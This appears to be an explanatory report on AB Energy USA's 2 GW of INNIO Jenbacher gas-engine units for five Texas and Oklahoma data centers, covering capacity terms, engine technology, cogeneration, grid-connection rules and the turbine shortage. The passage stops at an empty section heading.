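# AB Energy's 2 GW of gas-engine power for data centers in Texas and Oklahoma

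## The announcement and the terms needed to understand it

On 28 September 2026 AB Energy USA, the American subsidiary of the Italian company AB, announced that it had secured about 2 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity for five data center projects in Texas and Oklahoma. The power will come from AB's Ecomax modular units, installed at the data centers. Each unit has a gas engine, which is a piston engine that burns natural gas to turn an electric generator. INNIO makes the engines, which belong to its Jenbacher range. These details come from *AB Energy secures 2 GW of power projects for data centres* (2026), a summary of AB's press release by the energy research firm Enerdata.

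The 2 GW figure makes more sense as a quantity of equipment than as the size of a power station AB will own or the amount of electricity five data centers will receive. AB builds generating units, and 2 GW is roughly what the units for these projects could produce if all of them ran at full power. The word "secured" has no fixed contractual meaning, so it doesn't establish how much of this equipment customers are committed to buy.

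### Who does what in an on-site power project

INNIO makes the engines. AB is a packager, which means it buys engines and builds them into complete generating units with controls, cooling and exhaust treatment. AB's *The 250-megawatt energy core of the new U.S. data centers* (2025) describes an earlier order of 75 Ecomax modules for future data centers in Texas and Wyoming. AB was to build each module around an INNIO Jenbacher 620 engine at its factory in Orzinuovi, near Brescia. The modules were also to have selective catalytic reduction, an exhaust treatment that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

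The buyer was Conduit Power, a power developer, meaning a company that puts together a generating plant at a site and sells its output. Conduit says its purpose is to "design, build, own and operate" natural gas and battery plants. In the same release, AB's American manager, Giuseppe Fiorella, described AB as Conduit's main supplier. So in that case it is clear that AB sells the machines and Conduit owns the power plant.

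The work at the data center next to the power plant is often also divided, between an operator, which builds and runs the buildings, and a tenant, which uses the computing inside them. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW...* (Thomas, 2026) describes one such arrangement at Stargate Frontier, a campus in Shackelford County, Texas. The power company VoltaGrid holds the permit for the gas plant, Vantage Data Centers is building the campus, and OpenAI is the customer. The permit allows 620 gas engines with a total capacity of 2,582 megawatts (MW), more than AB's five projects combined.

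Many projects depart from this pattern. The data center company Crusoe signed directly with the engine maker Bergen Engines for about 750 MW, according to Power Online's *Bergen Engines Signs Approx. 750MW U.S. Power Agreement With Crusoe* (2026). Titus Low Carbon Ventures, a power developer, also plans the data center parks its generators would serve. EnergyTech's *Texas Projects Combine Natural Gas, Renewables, and AI for Next-Gen Data Centers* describes Titus's agreement with AB for up to 202 Ecomax units.

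A data center can also lease generators instead of owning them, which adds another company to the arrangement. In a deal covered by Power Online's *Accelerated Mobile Power Announces 1.7GW Fleet Expansion*, Siemens Energy (now Omterra) supplies the cores of 119 gas turbines, machines in which hot combustion gas spins a bladed shaft. Dynamis Power Solutions builds the cores into mobile generating packages. Its sister company, Accelerated Mobile Power, leases the packages to customers, with operation and maintenance included.

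AB can do more than deliver containers. AB (2026) advertises "turnkey" systems, meaning installations handed over ready to run, and the company expected to add 45 American jobs in 2026 to support engineering, maintenance and integration. These services don't make AB the owner, since a supplier can install an engine and service it for years while somebody else holds title.

The September 2026 announcement identifies AB as the supplier of generating units but does not make clear who will own the five plants. Ownership matters because the owner normally has to arrange the gas supply and stands to lose the most if the data center never opens.

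Even if a buyer were named, the equipment or the site could later change hands. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, relayed a Financial Times report that the AI company Anthropic had taken over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators from OnePWR, a firm in San Antonio. GW Ranch, a gas plant planned for West Texas, was a Pacifico Energy project when the state granted its air permit in January 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). By August, Amazon had confirmed that it had acquired the site, Thomas (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

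### How much 2 GW is

Watts measure power, the rate at which a machine produces or uses electricity. Energy is the total amount produced or used over a period of time. A 1,000-watt microwave that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy, an example from *Average Electricity Bill in Texas*, a household guide by the electricity retailer TXU Energy. A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, so generators with a combined output of 2 GW produce 2 million kWh each hour at full power.

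Households mostly pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour, a measure of total energy used. Companies that sell generators or plan data centers talk in megawatts, a measure of power, because the equipment has to meet demand at every moment. Computers can lose power during a shortfall even if the generators produce enough electricity over the year.

Texas homes give a sense of the scale. According to federal figures for 2025 that Bridges, in *What’s the Average Electricity Bill in Texas?*, cites, the average Texas home used 13,323 kWh over the year. Dividing by the number of hours in a year gives the home's average demand, and dividing 2 GW by that demand gives the number of homes:

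13,323 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1.52 kW per home

2,000,000 kW ÷ 1.52 kW ≈ 1.3 million homes

Texas has about 12.8 million residential customers, so 2 GW matches the average demand of roughly one home in ten. The result changes little with the year. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) table *2024 Average Monthly Bill* lists average use of 1,096 kWh a month for Texas homes, and at that rate 2 GW again matches the demand of about 1.3 million homes.

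The number of homes that 2 GW could supply depends on the season. Bridges estimates that the average home uses 1,927 kWh in August, when air conditioners run hard, and 642 kWh in February. That averages about 2.6 kW in August and a little under 1 kW in February, so 2 GW would cover some 770,000 homes in August or about 2.1 million in February. All these home counts also assume that every generator runs at full output around the clock, which no engine plant does for a whole year.

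### Nameplate capacity and firm capacity

A plant's nameplate capacity is the sum of its generators' ratings, and a generator's rating is the maximum output its maker specifies. Conduit Power gave the nameplate capacity of the 75 Ecomax 33 units it purchased from AB as 250 MW, or about 3.33 MW each. If AB's five new projects use the same model, 2 GW means about 600 units, an average of 120 per project.

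Firm capacity is the output that a plant's owner can rely on when some engines are out of service. An owner cannot promise a customer the full nameplate capacity because engines break down and stop for maintenance, so a plant with 75 engines will often have fewer than 75 available.

Suppose a hypothetical data center draws a steady 200 MW. Sixty Ecomax 33 engines could just meet that demand, but the site would run short if one failed. With 75 engines, it could lose 15 and still have enough power. That plant would have a nameplate capacity of 250 MW and, if the owner plans for at most 15 engines being out at once, a firm capacity of 200 MW. A real owner would choose the margin based on how often the engines fail, how long repairs take and what an outage would cost the tenant, so two plants with identical engines can have different firm capacities.

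The size of each machine also matters. One Ecomax 33 is about 1.3% of a 250 MW plant. The GW Ranch permit covers 35 turbines with a total of 7.65 GW, or nearly 220 MW each. Each turbine is about 3% of that plant's total, so losing one is tolerable. In a 250 MW plant, a single 220 MW turbine would provide almost the entire supply, and the owner would need a second one as backup.

AB's 2 GW is probably nameplate capacity, since suppliers sell machines. The computing load the engines can reliably carry by themselves will be smaller. With the hypothetical margin above, 2 GW of nameplate capacity would yield 1.6 GW of firm capacity.

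The industry also uses "firm" to describe contracts. A firm order is a binding purchase, not an option, a reservation or a framework agreement. When Conduit wrote that its purchase brought its "firm delivery pipeline" to about 300 MW, it meant machines on order, not how many of them will be running at any one time. Headline figures can mix binding and non-binding commitments. For example, of the 750 MW in Crusoe's agreement with Bergen, about 438 MW was under contract and 310 MW under a letter of intent.

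### On-site power, island mode and the grid

Grid power comes from a shared network that connects many power stations to many customers. On-site power, also called behind-the-meter power, comes from generators at the data center and reaches it without passing through the public grid. A data center with on-site power may also have a grid connection.

A plant with no connection to the public grid runs in island mode. Supply and demand on any electrical network must match at every moment, and a plant in island mode has to maintain that balance alone. When an engine trips on a large grid, power stations across the region make up the difference, usually without customers noticing. In island mode, the remaining engines have to pick up the load, with help from any battery storage, which can absorb or supply power within fractions of a second. Turbomachinery Magazine describes one on-site gas system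 that includes batteries for load balancing. The spare engines also have to be on site, so an owner in island mode will generally need more nameplate capacity for the same firm capacity than an owner who can fall back on the grid.

Owners with a grid connection can run the engines all day and keep the grid as a backup, or use grid power and hold the engines in reserve. According to Power Online, Crusoe often uses on-site generation alongside grid power and chooses the mix for each campus.

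Some sites will start disconnected from the grid and connect later. Amazon's GW Ranch is to start entirely disconnected from the Texas grid, and a company spokesperson told Thomas that it was designed to move to grid service "as interconnection timelines allow". After such a switch, the same generators can become backups. An engine that powers a data center day and night might run for most of the 8,760 hours in a year, while the same engine used as a backup might run for a few hundred. Its nameplate capacity would not change, but running day and night it would produce many times more energy and burn many times more gas. Enerdata describes AB's five projects as "on-site", which does not specify whether they will be islands, connected sites, or islands that connect later.

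Two organisations run most of the grid in the area where the five projects are located. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, serves most of Texas, and SPP, the Southwest Power Pool, covers a region that includes Oklahoma. Getting a grid connection takes time, so when a company started can determine what kind of power it uses. Kent Draper, chief commercial officer of the data center developer IREN, said in The Texas Tribune's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* (2025) that his company could prioritise renewable energy in Texas only because it had begun work there years earlier, in time to secure a grid connection.

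## AB's gas-engine units before the data center orders

For most of its history, AB sold fairly small power plants to farms, factories and hospitals. It specializes in cogeneration, producing electricity and useful heat from the same fuel. Angelo Baronchelli founded the company in 1981 in Orzinuovi, where he had grown up in a farming family. He was 21 and had trained as an electrical technician, and the company first built electrical and automation systems for farms, according to the company history in AB's *Group*.

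The company made its first cogeneration modules in 1992 and began designing the Ecomax, which fits a whole plant into a container, in 1996. It opened its first foreign branch in Madrid in 2007 and its present factory complex in Orzinuovi in 2009, as AB (2021) recounted on its fortieth anniversary. It later added a second product line, equipment that purifies biogas into a substitute for natural gas. Deganello reported in *Brescia-based Ab ready to supply CHP plants for data centres* that the company had 1,500 employees around the time of the Conduit order and aimed for €500 million in revenue that year.

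By September 2025 AB had installed more than 1,950 systems with a total capacity of over 2,250 MW, according to the Titus Low Carbon Ventures (2025) press release announcing its agreement with AB. That averages about 1.2 MW per system. Pfizer, a drug company that AB features in its marketing, bought a single Ecomax of about 1.8 MW for a factory. Energy Live News (2019) put AB's total at more than 1,600 MW in July 2019, so the company had been adding a little over 100 MW a year. The 2 GW for Texas and Oklahoma is nearly as much as AB had installed in its first 44 years.

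In the Titus release, AB also describes itself as the largest wholesale Jenbacher customer in the world. AB has worked with Jenbacher since at least 2011, when GE, which then owned Jenbacher, signed a multiyear agreement with AB covering engines for farm biogas plants. GE later estimated that AB had about 1,100 Jenbacher engines in use.

In its November 2025 release on the Conduit order, AB wrote that it had operated in the United States since 2012, while AB (2026) gave the year as 2014. One date might refer to the subsidiary and the other to its first plant, but AB didn't explain the difference in either release. Its early American customers were manufacturers, healthcare facilities, greenhouses, wastewater sites and dairies. Baronchelli told Deganello that the Conduit order was one of AB's first of this type and certainly the first of its size.

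### How a J620 makes electricity

The Ecomax 33 uses a Jenbacher J620, a 20-cylinder V engine with a displacement of about 125 liters, some 60 times that of an ordinary car engine. Jenbacher dates the design to 1989. The engine turns gas into electricity in six steps.

1. Natural gas and air mix at low pressure before they reach the turbocharger. The mixture is lean, meaning that it contains more air than the gas needs to burn. The flow rates in *Technische Beschreibung BHKW JMS 620 GS-N.LC* (2023), a specification for a German J620, work out at about 35 kg of air per kilogram of gas, roughly twice what methane needs. The extra air keeps the flame cooler, so less nitrogen oxide forms.
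2. The turbocharger, which runs on the energy of the exhaust, compresses the mixture. Compression heats it, so coolers then take heat out. A cooler mixture is denser, which puts more fuel into each cylinder.
3. A piston moves down and the mixture flows into the cylinder. The piston then moves up and squeezes the mixture to about a tenth of its volume.
4. A spark plug ignites gas in a small chamber at the top of the cylinder, and flames shoot from there into the main space. A spark alone would have trouble igniting such a lean mixture reliably.
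5. The burning gas expands and drives the piston down, which turns the crankshaft. Each cylinder fires once every two turns. At 1,500 turns a minute, the 20 cylinders together fire 250 times a second. The piston's next upward stroke pushes the exhaust out toward the turbocharger.
6. The crankshaft drives a generator, in which a spinning magnetic field produces current in copper coils. The German unit converts 3,197 kW of shaft power into 3,125 kW of electricity, a loss of about 2%.

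A typical generator for this engine turns at 1,500 revolutions a minute to produce 50 Hz current, the European standard, but the American grid runs at 60 Hz. For American use, Jenbacher keeps the engine at 1,500 revolutions a minute and puts a gearbox between it and the generator (Jenbacher, 2026). This slightly lowers the J620's listed maximum output, from 3,509 kW at 50 Hz to 3,485 kW at 60 Hz.

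### Output, efficiency and start time

At best, the 60 Hz version converts 45.5% of its fuel's energy into electricity. This figure is based on the gas's lower heating value, which leaves out the energy that escapes in the exhaust's water vapor. American suppliers usually bill by the higher heating value, which is about 11% greater for natural gas and puts the efficiency at about 41%. Jenbacher also allows a 5% tolerance on fuel use, so an engine can burn 5% more than stated and still meet its specification.

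Efficiency also falls when an engine runs below full output. The German J620's efficiency is 42.9% at full load, 41.7% at three-quarters load and 39.3% at half load. An owner who keeps many engines running at part load, so that the others can raise their output if one fails, therefore burns more fuel for the same amount of power.

Hot weather and altitude reduce output. Hot or thin air contains less oxygen per cubic meter, so the turbocharger has to work harder to fill the cylinders. A hotter mixture is also more likely to knock, meaning that part of it ignites on its own, which can damage the engine. In its data sheet for hot and humid countries, Jenbacher rates the J620 at 3,349 kW with intake air of up to 40 °C (104 °F) at sites no more than 50 meters above sea level. *Technical Description Genset JGS 620 GS-N.L* (2026) gives 3,239 kW for an engine at Mount Magnet in Western Australia,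 rated for 450 meters and 40 °C. That is about 3% less, though the two engines may differ in other ways.

AB's *Technical Details* bases the standard Ecomax ratings on an altitude of 500 meters and outdoor temperatures of up to 35 °C. AB describes the ratings as nominal, not guaranteed, and doesn't subtract the electricity that the unit's own fans and pumps use. Midland, in west Texas, is about 850 meters above sea level and regularly gets hotter than 35 °C in summer. If heat and altitude reduced the full 2 GW by 3%, the loss would be 60 MW, or the output of about 18 engines.

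A standard J620 needs up to two and a half minutes to reach full output from a warm standstill. *Technische Beschreibung BHKW JMS 620 GS-N.LC* lists about 15 seconds to reach running speed, 10 to 12 seconds to synchronize with the grid and two minutes to take up the load. For backup power at data centers, INNIO sells a fast-start version that reaches full load in under 45 seconds. The chart in INNIO's *Enhancing Efficiency for Data Centres* (2025) assumes that the engine is already warm and lubricated, and it leaves out synchronization.

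Jenbacher rates the fast-start J620 at 3,091 kW for 60 Hz, about 11% below the best standard version. AB's data center brochure lists fast start as an option, but the big American orders probably don't use it, because the units for Titus and Conduit average about 3.33 MW each, more than the fast-start engine can produce. The Titus release advertises "fast-start" generation, but the phrase may just mean that gas engines start faster than most power stations.

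### What AB adds in an Ecomax 33

The number in an Ecomax's name is roughly its output in hundreds of kilowatts. AB's catalogue, *La soluzione in package modulare più apprezzata al mondo*, lists the Ecomax 33 at 3,352 kW.

At minimum, Jenbacher supplies an engine and generator on a frame, a control panel and a gas train, which is the assembly of pipes and valves that regulates the fuel supply. A J620 set like this is 9.5 meters long and weighs about 37 metric tons. It still needs fresh air, cooling, an exhaust stack, an electrical connection and enough soundproofing for people to live nearby. The German J620 produces 101 decibels at a distance of one meter, and its unsilenced exhaust produces 123.

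AB builds a soundproofed enclosure around the engine, with silencers on the air inlets, the air outlets and the chimney. Fans ventilate the engine room, and a cooling circuit carries heat away from the engine. Medium-voltage switchgear connects the generator to the electrical network, and low-voltage panels power the unit's own equipment. A control system supervises the unit and sends data to AB's control room, where staff monitor plants remotely and plan repairs. The exhaust passes through a selective catalytic reduction system, which uses urea from a tank in the module, and a second catalyst that removes carbon monoxide.

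AB's catalogue includes an emergency cooler, which is especially important for a data center. It lets a cogeneration unit's engine keep running without slowing down when the customer uses only some of its heat or none.

AB does most of the assembly in Orzinuovi. Robotic lines cut, bend and weld the enclosure. Workers put the plant together once to check that everything fits, paint the module, place the engine inside and install the electrical, mechanical and hydraulic systems. Crews at the site still prepare foundations, bring in gas, lay cables, and connect and test the equipment. But they don't need to build an engine hall or fit out each engine in the open, and they can prepare the ground while the factory builds the units.

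It is hard to say how much time or money this saves, because AB promises lower costs, less risk and quicker installation in the catalogue and on its American product page, *ECOMAX*, but gives no figures. The catalogue also says that an Ecomax needs no building permit, but it is Italian and presumably refers to Italian rules. A more certain benefit is that the owner can move the units. If a data center gets a grid connection and no longer needs all its engines, a containerized one is easier to sell than one inside a building.

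Standard designs can also simplify official review. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Catalog of CHP Technologies* (2017) describes a New York State program that can more easily approve standardized combined heat and power (CHP, or cogeneration) equipment for incentives in advance. With about 600 nearly identical units, AB can also reuse much of its engineering from one project to the next.

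Jenbacher also packages its engines for data centers. It offers the J620 in a two-level container, with the engine and generator below and the radiator, ventilation and silencer above. AB therefore competes to some extent with its own supplier.

### The energy balance of one unit

An engine turns only part of its fuel's energy into motion. Most of the rest becomes heat in the cooling water, the oil, the compressed mixture and the exhaust. A cogeneration plant collects much of this heat by passing water through heat exchangers. The table uses AB's catalogue figures for one Ecomax 33 at full output. The right-hand column shows the same engine when nobody uses the heat.

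| Energy flow | Cogeneration | Power only |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in | 7,373 kW | 7,373 kW |
| Electricity | 3,352 kW | 3,352 kW |
| Hot water from the engine circuit | 1,766 kW | 0 |
| Hot water from the exhaust | 1,387 kW | 0 |
| Lost | 868 kW | 4,021 kW |
| Useful share of the fuel energy | 88% | 45% |

The engine burns the same fuel and makes the same electricity in both cases. Total efficiency is nearly twice as high in the left-hand column because a customer uses 3,153 kW of heat as hot water, which would otherwise be released into the air.

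Most real plants fall between the two columns or a little above them. The German J620 recovers heat from its cooling circuits but not from its exhaust, and its total efficiency is 65.6%. AB also sells a greenhouse version of the Ecomax 33 that condenses water vapor in the exhaust, which brings the total to about 96%. Growers can also use the carbon dioxide to help plants grow. AB's American product page advertises efficiency of "up to 100%", which is more plausible than it sounds because the fuel's lower heating value doesn't count the energy in the water vapor.

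The fuel saving depends on what cogeneration replaces. In AB's illustration, a cogeneration plant burns 100 units of fuel to make 41 units of electricity and 44 of heat. Making the same amounts separately takes 154 units, with 102 burned at a power station that is 40% efficient and 52 in a boiler, so cogeneration saves about 35%. The average American power plant wastes two-thirds of its fuel as heat, according to RTI's *Cogeneration’s Advantage* (2026), and against that plant the saving would be about 43%. Against a modern combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, the saving would be about 21% if the plant were 55% efficient.

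Adding heat and electricity can also mislead. ASHRAE's *Combined Heat and Power Systems*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, cautions that cogeneration efficiency is "not as simple as adding outputs and dividing by fuel inputs". A plant at 88% efficiency isn't twice as valuable as one at 45%, because a kilowatt-hour of electricity can run a computer, a motor or a heater, while a kilowatt-hour of heat in 90 °C water is useful only to someone nearby who needs heat.

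### What a data center could do with the heat

Cogeneration works best for customers that need heat for much of the year. New York University's 13.4 MW plant supplies its Washington Square campus with electricity and steam, and it kept the campus running when Hurricane Sandy cut off the local grid in 2012, as RTI recounts. A data center operator, by contrast, has to get rid of heat, because nearly all the electricity the computers use turns into it.

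AB uses trigeneration, which produces electricity, heat and cooling from one fuel. The cooling comes from an absorption chiller, which uses heat to make cold water. Inside the chiller, water evaporates at very low pressure and draws heat from the data center's cooling loop. A salt solution absorbs the vapor. Hot water from the engines then boils the absorbed water back out of the solution, and the vapor condenses and begins the cycle again. An ordinary electric chiller uses a compressor instead, which needs far more electricity.

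A simple absorption chiller typically provides about 0.7 kW of cooling for each kilowatt of heat, and a good electric chiller about 5 kW for each kilowatt of electricity. With those ratios, the heat from one Ecomax 33 is worth this much:

3,153 kW of heat × 0.7 ≈ 2,200 kW of cooling

2,200 kW of cooling ÷ 5 ≈ 440 kW of electricity saved

The saving is about 13% of the unit's electrical output. The cooling would remove roughly two-thirds of the heat from computers drawing 3,352 kW. This benefit is real but smaller than AB's marketing suggests. Its brochure puts cooling at up to 40% of a data center's energy use, and *Cogeneration in data centres* puts it at about 50%. With an electric chiller as efficient as the one above, cooling would take closer to 17%, plus some power for fans and pumps.

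There are also practical reasons not to use the engines' waste heat for cooling. Absorption chillers cost money, take up space, and add work to a project whose main aim is to get power quickly. They must release heat at a fairly low temperature, which in a Texas summer usually means using cooling towers that evaporate water. The engines' own radiators run much hotter and can work without evaporating water. If several engines stop, the data center loses cooling along with power, so it needs electric chillers as a backup. Where computers can tolerate warm cooling water, outside air can provide much of the cooling without any chiller.

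Operators could also sell the heat, but hot water is expensive to move far, so they would need a greenhouse, factory or town close to the site. European developers have a stronger reason to look for a buyer because EU Directive 2023/1791 requires heat recovery in new facilities, as AB pointed out when it announced the Conduit order.

AB still promotes cogeneration to American data centers. Its North American sales director made the case for it in an August 2026 trade magazine article, *The Forgotten Generation* (Fiorella, 2026). But an Ecomax doesn't have to recover heat. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AB Energy USA*, an entry in a government equipment catalogue, lists both cogeneration and "Gas to Power" among the uses of AB's units.

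The American orders seem to be for plants that make only electricity. AB called the 75 units for Conduit "cogeneration plants", but Conduit Power called them "Power Generation Units". The Titus Low Carbon Ventures release covers batteries, solar, wind and a grid connection but mentions no use for the engines' heat. If the five projects in Texas and Oklahoma also make only electricity, about 600 units at full output would release some 2.4 GW of heat, more than their electrical output.

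## Why data center developers began buying their own generators

Grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable than anything a data center can produce for itself, so operators have mostly bought generators as backups. Developers began buying them as a main source of power because of long waits for grid connections. A developer who requests several hundred megawatts in Texas today may not get the full amount until the 2030s, and the wait for a large gas turbine may be almost as long. Gas engines are less efficient than the best gas power plants, but manufacturers can deliver them sooner.

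### How a large customer connects to the Texas grid

ERCOT counts any site with a peak demand of more than 75 MW as a large user. A new connection process for these users, with six main steps, took effect in June 2026 (ERCOT, 2026).

1. The developer asks the local transmission utility, which owns the power lines, for a connection. The developer pays a study fee and shows that it controls the site.
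2. ERCOT receives technical studies of the project and a dynamic model, which simulates how the data center will behave when the grid's voltage or frequency suddenly changes.
3. ERCOT sorts the projects. Those that earlier studies already cover can become "base load" and keep the capacity from those studies. Others with some studies behind them become "studied load", and the rest wait for a later batch.
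4. ERCOT studies the qualifying projects together and allocates megawatts to each for every year from 2028 to 2032. A studied load may get everything it asked for, a part, or nothing in that batch.
5. Developers post financial security and prove that they have the land. ERCOT publishes a final transmission plan, and the utilities build the lines and substations.
6. ERCOT checks that the grid will stay stable with the new load and gives permission to energize. The data center then raises its demand in stages, often over several years.

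Most of the wait comes from the fourth and fifth steps. ERCOT used to study projects one at a time, and each new project could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it, forcing costly restudies. Studying projects in batches should fix that problem, but it can't do much to shorten construction, since a new high-voltage line takes years to plan and build.

By June 2026 large users had asked ERCOT for more than 438 GW, and by August for about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it for data centers. ERCOT's record peak demand is 85.5 GW. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* cautions that neither total is a forecast of what developers will build. Joining the queue for power took little more than filling out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, and some developers file duplicate requests for the same project. Argus' *Texas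 halts data center approvals* (2026) reported that one utility, American Electric Power, had submitted about 45 GW, more than half of the state's record peak.

A better guide is the amount that qualified for "Batch Zero", the first group of projects that ERCOT will study together. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, told Texas legislators that about 205 GW was eligible. His slides, *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), listed 150 projects with about 65 GW that could enter as base load, and 127 projects with about 114 GW that would have to compete for the grid's remaining capacity. ERCOT had not yet sorted the other 25 GW or so. Even this smaller total is 2.4 times the record peak, so many of these projects will probably get less power than they asked for, or get it late.

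How long a developer waits depends heavily on when it started. Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading* puts the typical wait for a standard grid connection at seven years, though this seems to be a national figure. In Texas, a base load project might connect within a year or two. A developer starting now cannot apply for the next batch until summer 2027 and would then wait for the study, the transmission plan and the new lines.

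### Texas rules since 2025

The Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 6 (SB 6) in 2025, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June. At the time, ERCOT expected 130 to 150 GW of additional demand by 2030, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The law covers new loads of 75 MW or more, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), which regulates the state's electricity industry, writes the detailed rules.

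Under SB 6, large customers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and show that they control their site, according to Foley's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. They must also disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state. The fee is trivial for a company planning a campus worth billions, so the disclosures and later financial commitments probably do more to discourage speculative requests.

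The law also requires new large customers to accept cuts during power shortages, when ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect load to protect the grid. They must disclose backup generators that can cover at least half of their site's demand. In an emergency, ERCOT can tell them to run those generators or reduce their consumption. ERCOT gives that order only after using nearly all its other options, according to slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025).

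SB 6 also made it harder for data centers to take over the output of existing power plants. An existing plant needs an ERCOT study and PUCT approval before it can share a site with a large customer (Balch, 2025). The restriction covers only plants that existed before September 2025. Vegas told legislators that a generator coming online now beside a data center would not face the same treatment. The law gives developers a reason to buy new machines, such as AB's, instead of contracting with an existing plant.

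ERCOT proposed its batch process in January 2026. In March the PUCT published draft connection standards that would impose substantial financial obligations on large customers, according to Boldt, a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig. ERCOT's board adopted the batch rules on 2 June, and the PUCT approved them on 18 June.

The batch rules include two faster routes. One is for customers who build their own generation and agree to limit what they draw from the grid. A hypothetical 300 MW data center that could reliably produce 200 MW on site might need only 100 MW of transmission capacity, which is much easier to find. The other route is for customers who let ERCOT automatically reduce their consumption when local lines are overloaded. On-site engines would help these customers too, because their computers could keep running while the site drew less from the grid.

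Abbott meanwhile began setting his own standards, directing the PUCT on 10 June to make data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). His priorities for the 2027 legislative session included requiring new data centers to add generation to the grid, requiring water-saving cooling systems and repealing the industry's sales tax exemptions, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. These remain proposals until the legislature acts, but several companies, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, publicly committed to the governor's standards in August, according to Patel's *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (2026).

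A data center operator can add generation without owning it. For example, the power company NRG is negotiating to build a 1.2 GW gas plant in Texas backed by a contract with a large cloud company. NRG's chief executive said this approach would thrive if the state became more restrictive (Martucci, 2026, *NRG nears 1.2-GW hyperscaler deal amid Texas data center pause*).

### The August 2026 pause

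Abbott ordered the pause in a letter to the PUCT and ERCOT on 3 August 2026. He told them to audit every data center in ERCOT's connection process before letting any more advance, and to deny a connection to any project that broke the rules. The audit covers tax incentives, water, ownership and effects on neighbors. It also covers how much of its own power each project will supply, including its progress in buying or building on-site generators, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

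ERCOT stopped work on Batch Zero the same day. It told developers in its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) that it would not issue the project classifications due on 7 August.

The order affects about 300 data centers of 75 MW or more in Batch Zero. It also holds up 17 large loads, mostly data centers, that needed only permission to energize. Those 17 would eventually draw about 6.6 GW, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). ERCOT is also sending questions to smaller projects, down to 25 MW. An April count listed 157 data centers and cryptocurrency sites of this size, with a combined demand of almost 8.8 GW.

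The order, which some coverage called a moratorium, is one only for grid connections. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) concluded that it is "not a moratorium on data center development". Companies can still buy land, put up buildings and order generators. ERCOT told Utility Dive that "truly islanded" facilities, which never connect to the grid, would generally fall outside the process, though they might have to register with the PUCT. The order also doesn't apply to the parts of Texas outside ERCOT, such as much of the Panhandle, which belongs to SPP.

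ERCOT aimed to file its audit report by 10 December 2026. Its general counsel, Chad Seely, told the PUCT in August that the Batch Zero study would miss its deadline of 9 April 2027 and that he could not give a new date. The legislature's 2027 session might cause further delays. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the order could delay 49.8 GW of data center demand and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to POWER's *Batch Zero*.

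AB announced its 2 GW exactly eight weeks after Abbott's letter. Companies usually need longer than that to choose sites and negotiate for hundreds of engines, so the pause probably came too late to be the main reason for these five projects, though it gave developers another reason to want on-site power. The pause could affect the Texas projects in the group a great deal if they need a grid connection on opening day, but it may hardly affect them if they will run independently of the grid.

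### Connecting and self-supply in Oklahoma

In most of Texas, customers can choose among competing electricity retailers, but an Oklahoma customer usually has to buy from the utility that serves its area. A developer there asks that utility for service, and the utility asks SPP to study whether the regional transmission network can carry the load. If it can't, somebody has to pay for and build upgrades before the data center can draw its full power.

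The utility must also have enough generating capacity. SPP requires its utilities to hold a reserve above their expected peak demand (16% for summer 2026), so a utility might need about 580 MW to serve a new 500 MW customer. ERCOT's retailers have no such requirement. An Oklahoma utility without spare capacity may have to buy or build a power plant, so the turbine shortage can delay a grid connection too.

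In 2025 SPP drew up a faster process for large customers that bring new generation, with a target of 90 days for the study. This could make the paperwork much faster, but the customer still needs the lines and generators that the study calls for.

Oklahoma also made it easier for a data center to avoid the utility. State law gives electricity suppliers exclusive territories, which limits who else can sell power there. Senate Bill 480 of 2025 gave large customers a way to generate electricity from natural gas on their own sites, which suits AB's engines well. A data center that runs its own engines is plainly supplying itself, but a separate power developer that owns the engines and charges for their output is acting more like a utility, so its contracts would need to fit the new law closely. A data center that wants backup from the grid still needs an agreement with the local utility.

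### The gas turbine shortage

A developer who gives up on the grid would ordinarily look first at large gas turbines, the standard machines for big gas power plants. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power make most of them. Power 107 reported waits of five to seven years for the most efficient large models in early 2026. By June, lead times had stretched to as much as seven or eight years, according to Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026).

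GE Vernova had an 83 GW backlog in January 2026, including both firm orders and reserved factory slots. It planned to produce about 20 GW a year, so the backlog would take roughly four years to fill. Mitsubishi had already committed most of its production for 2027 and 2028.

Turbine makers are expanding cautiously. The last American boom in gas plants peaked in 2002, when companies added a record 100 GW, and orders then collapsed, leaving factories with too little work. Few suppliers can also cast the blades and other parts of a large turbine that must survive extreme heat. Siemens Energy plans to spend about $1 billion on its factory in Charlotte, North Carolina, and the shortage has drawn the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia back to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

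Companies that ordered turbines early have a big advantage. Joulent, the power development arm of the investment firm Engine No. 1, is working with Chevron on Kilby, a 2.67 GW gas plant beside a planned Microsoft data center in west Texas. Engine No. 1 had secured about 4 GW of turbines before it had a partner or a customer. Joulent's chief financial officer, Brian Boland, told Argus that this was "critical" to meeting Microsoft's 2028 schedule. Most developers did not take that risk, and they now have to buy another company's delivery slot or choose a smaller machine.

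### Engines compared with turbines

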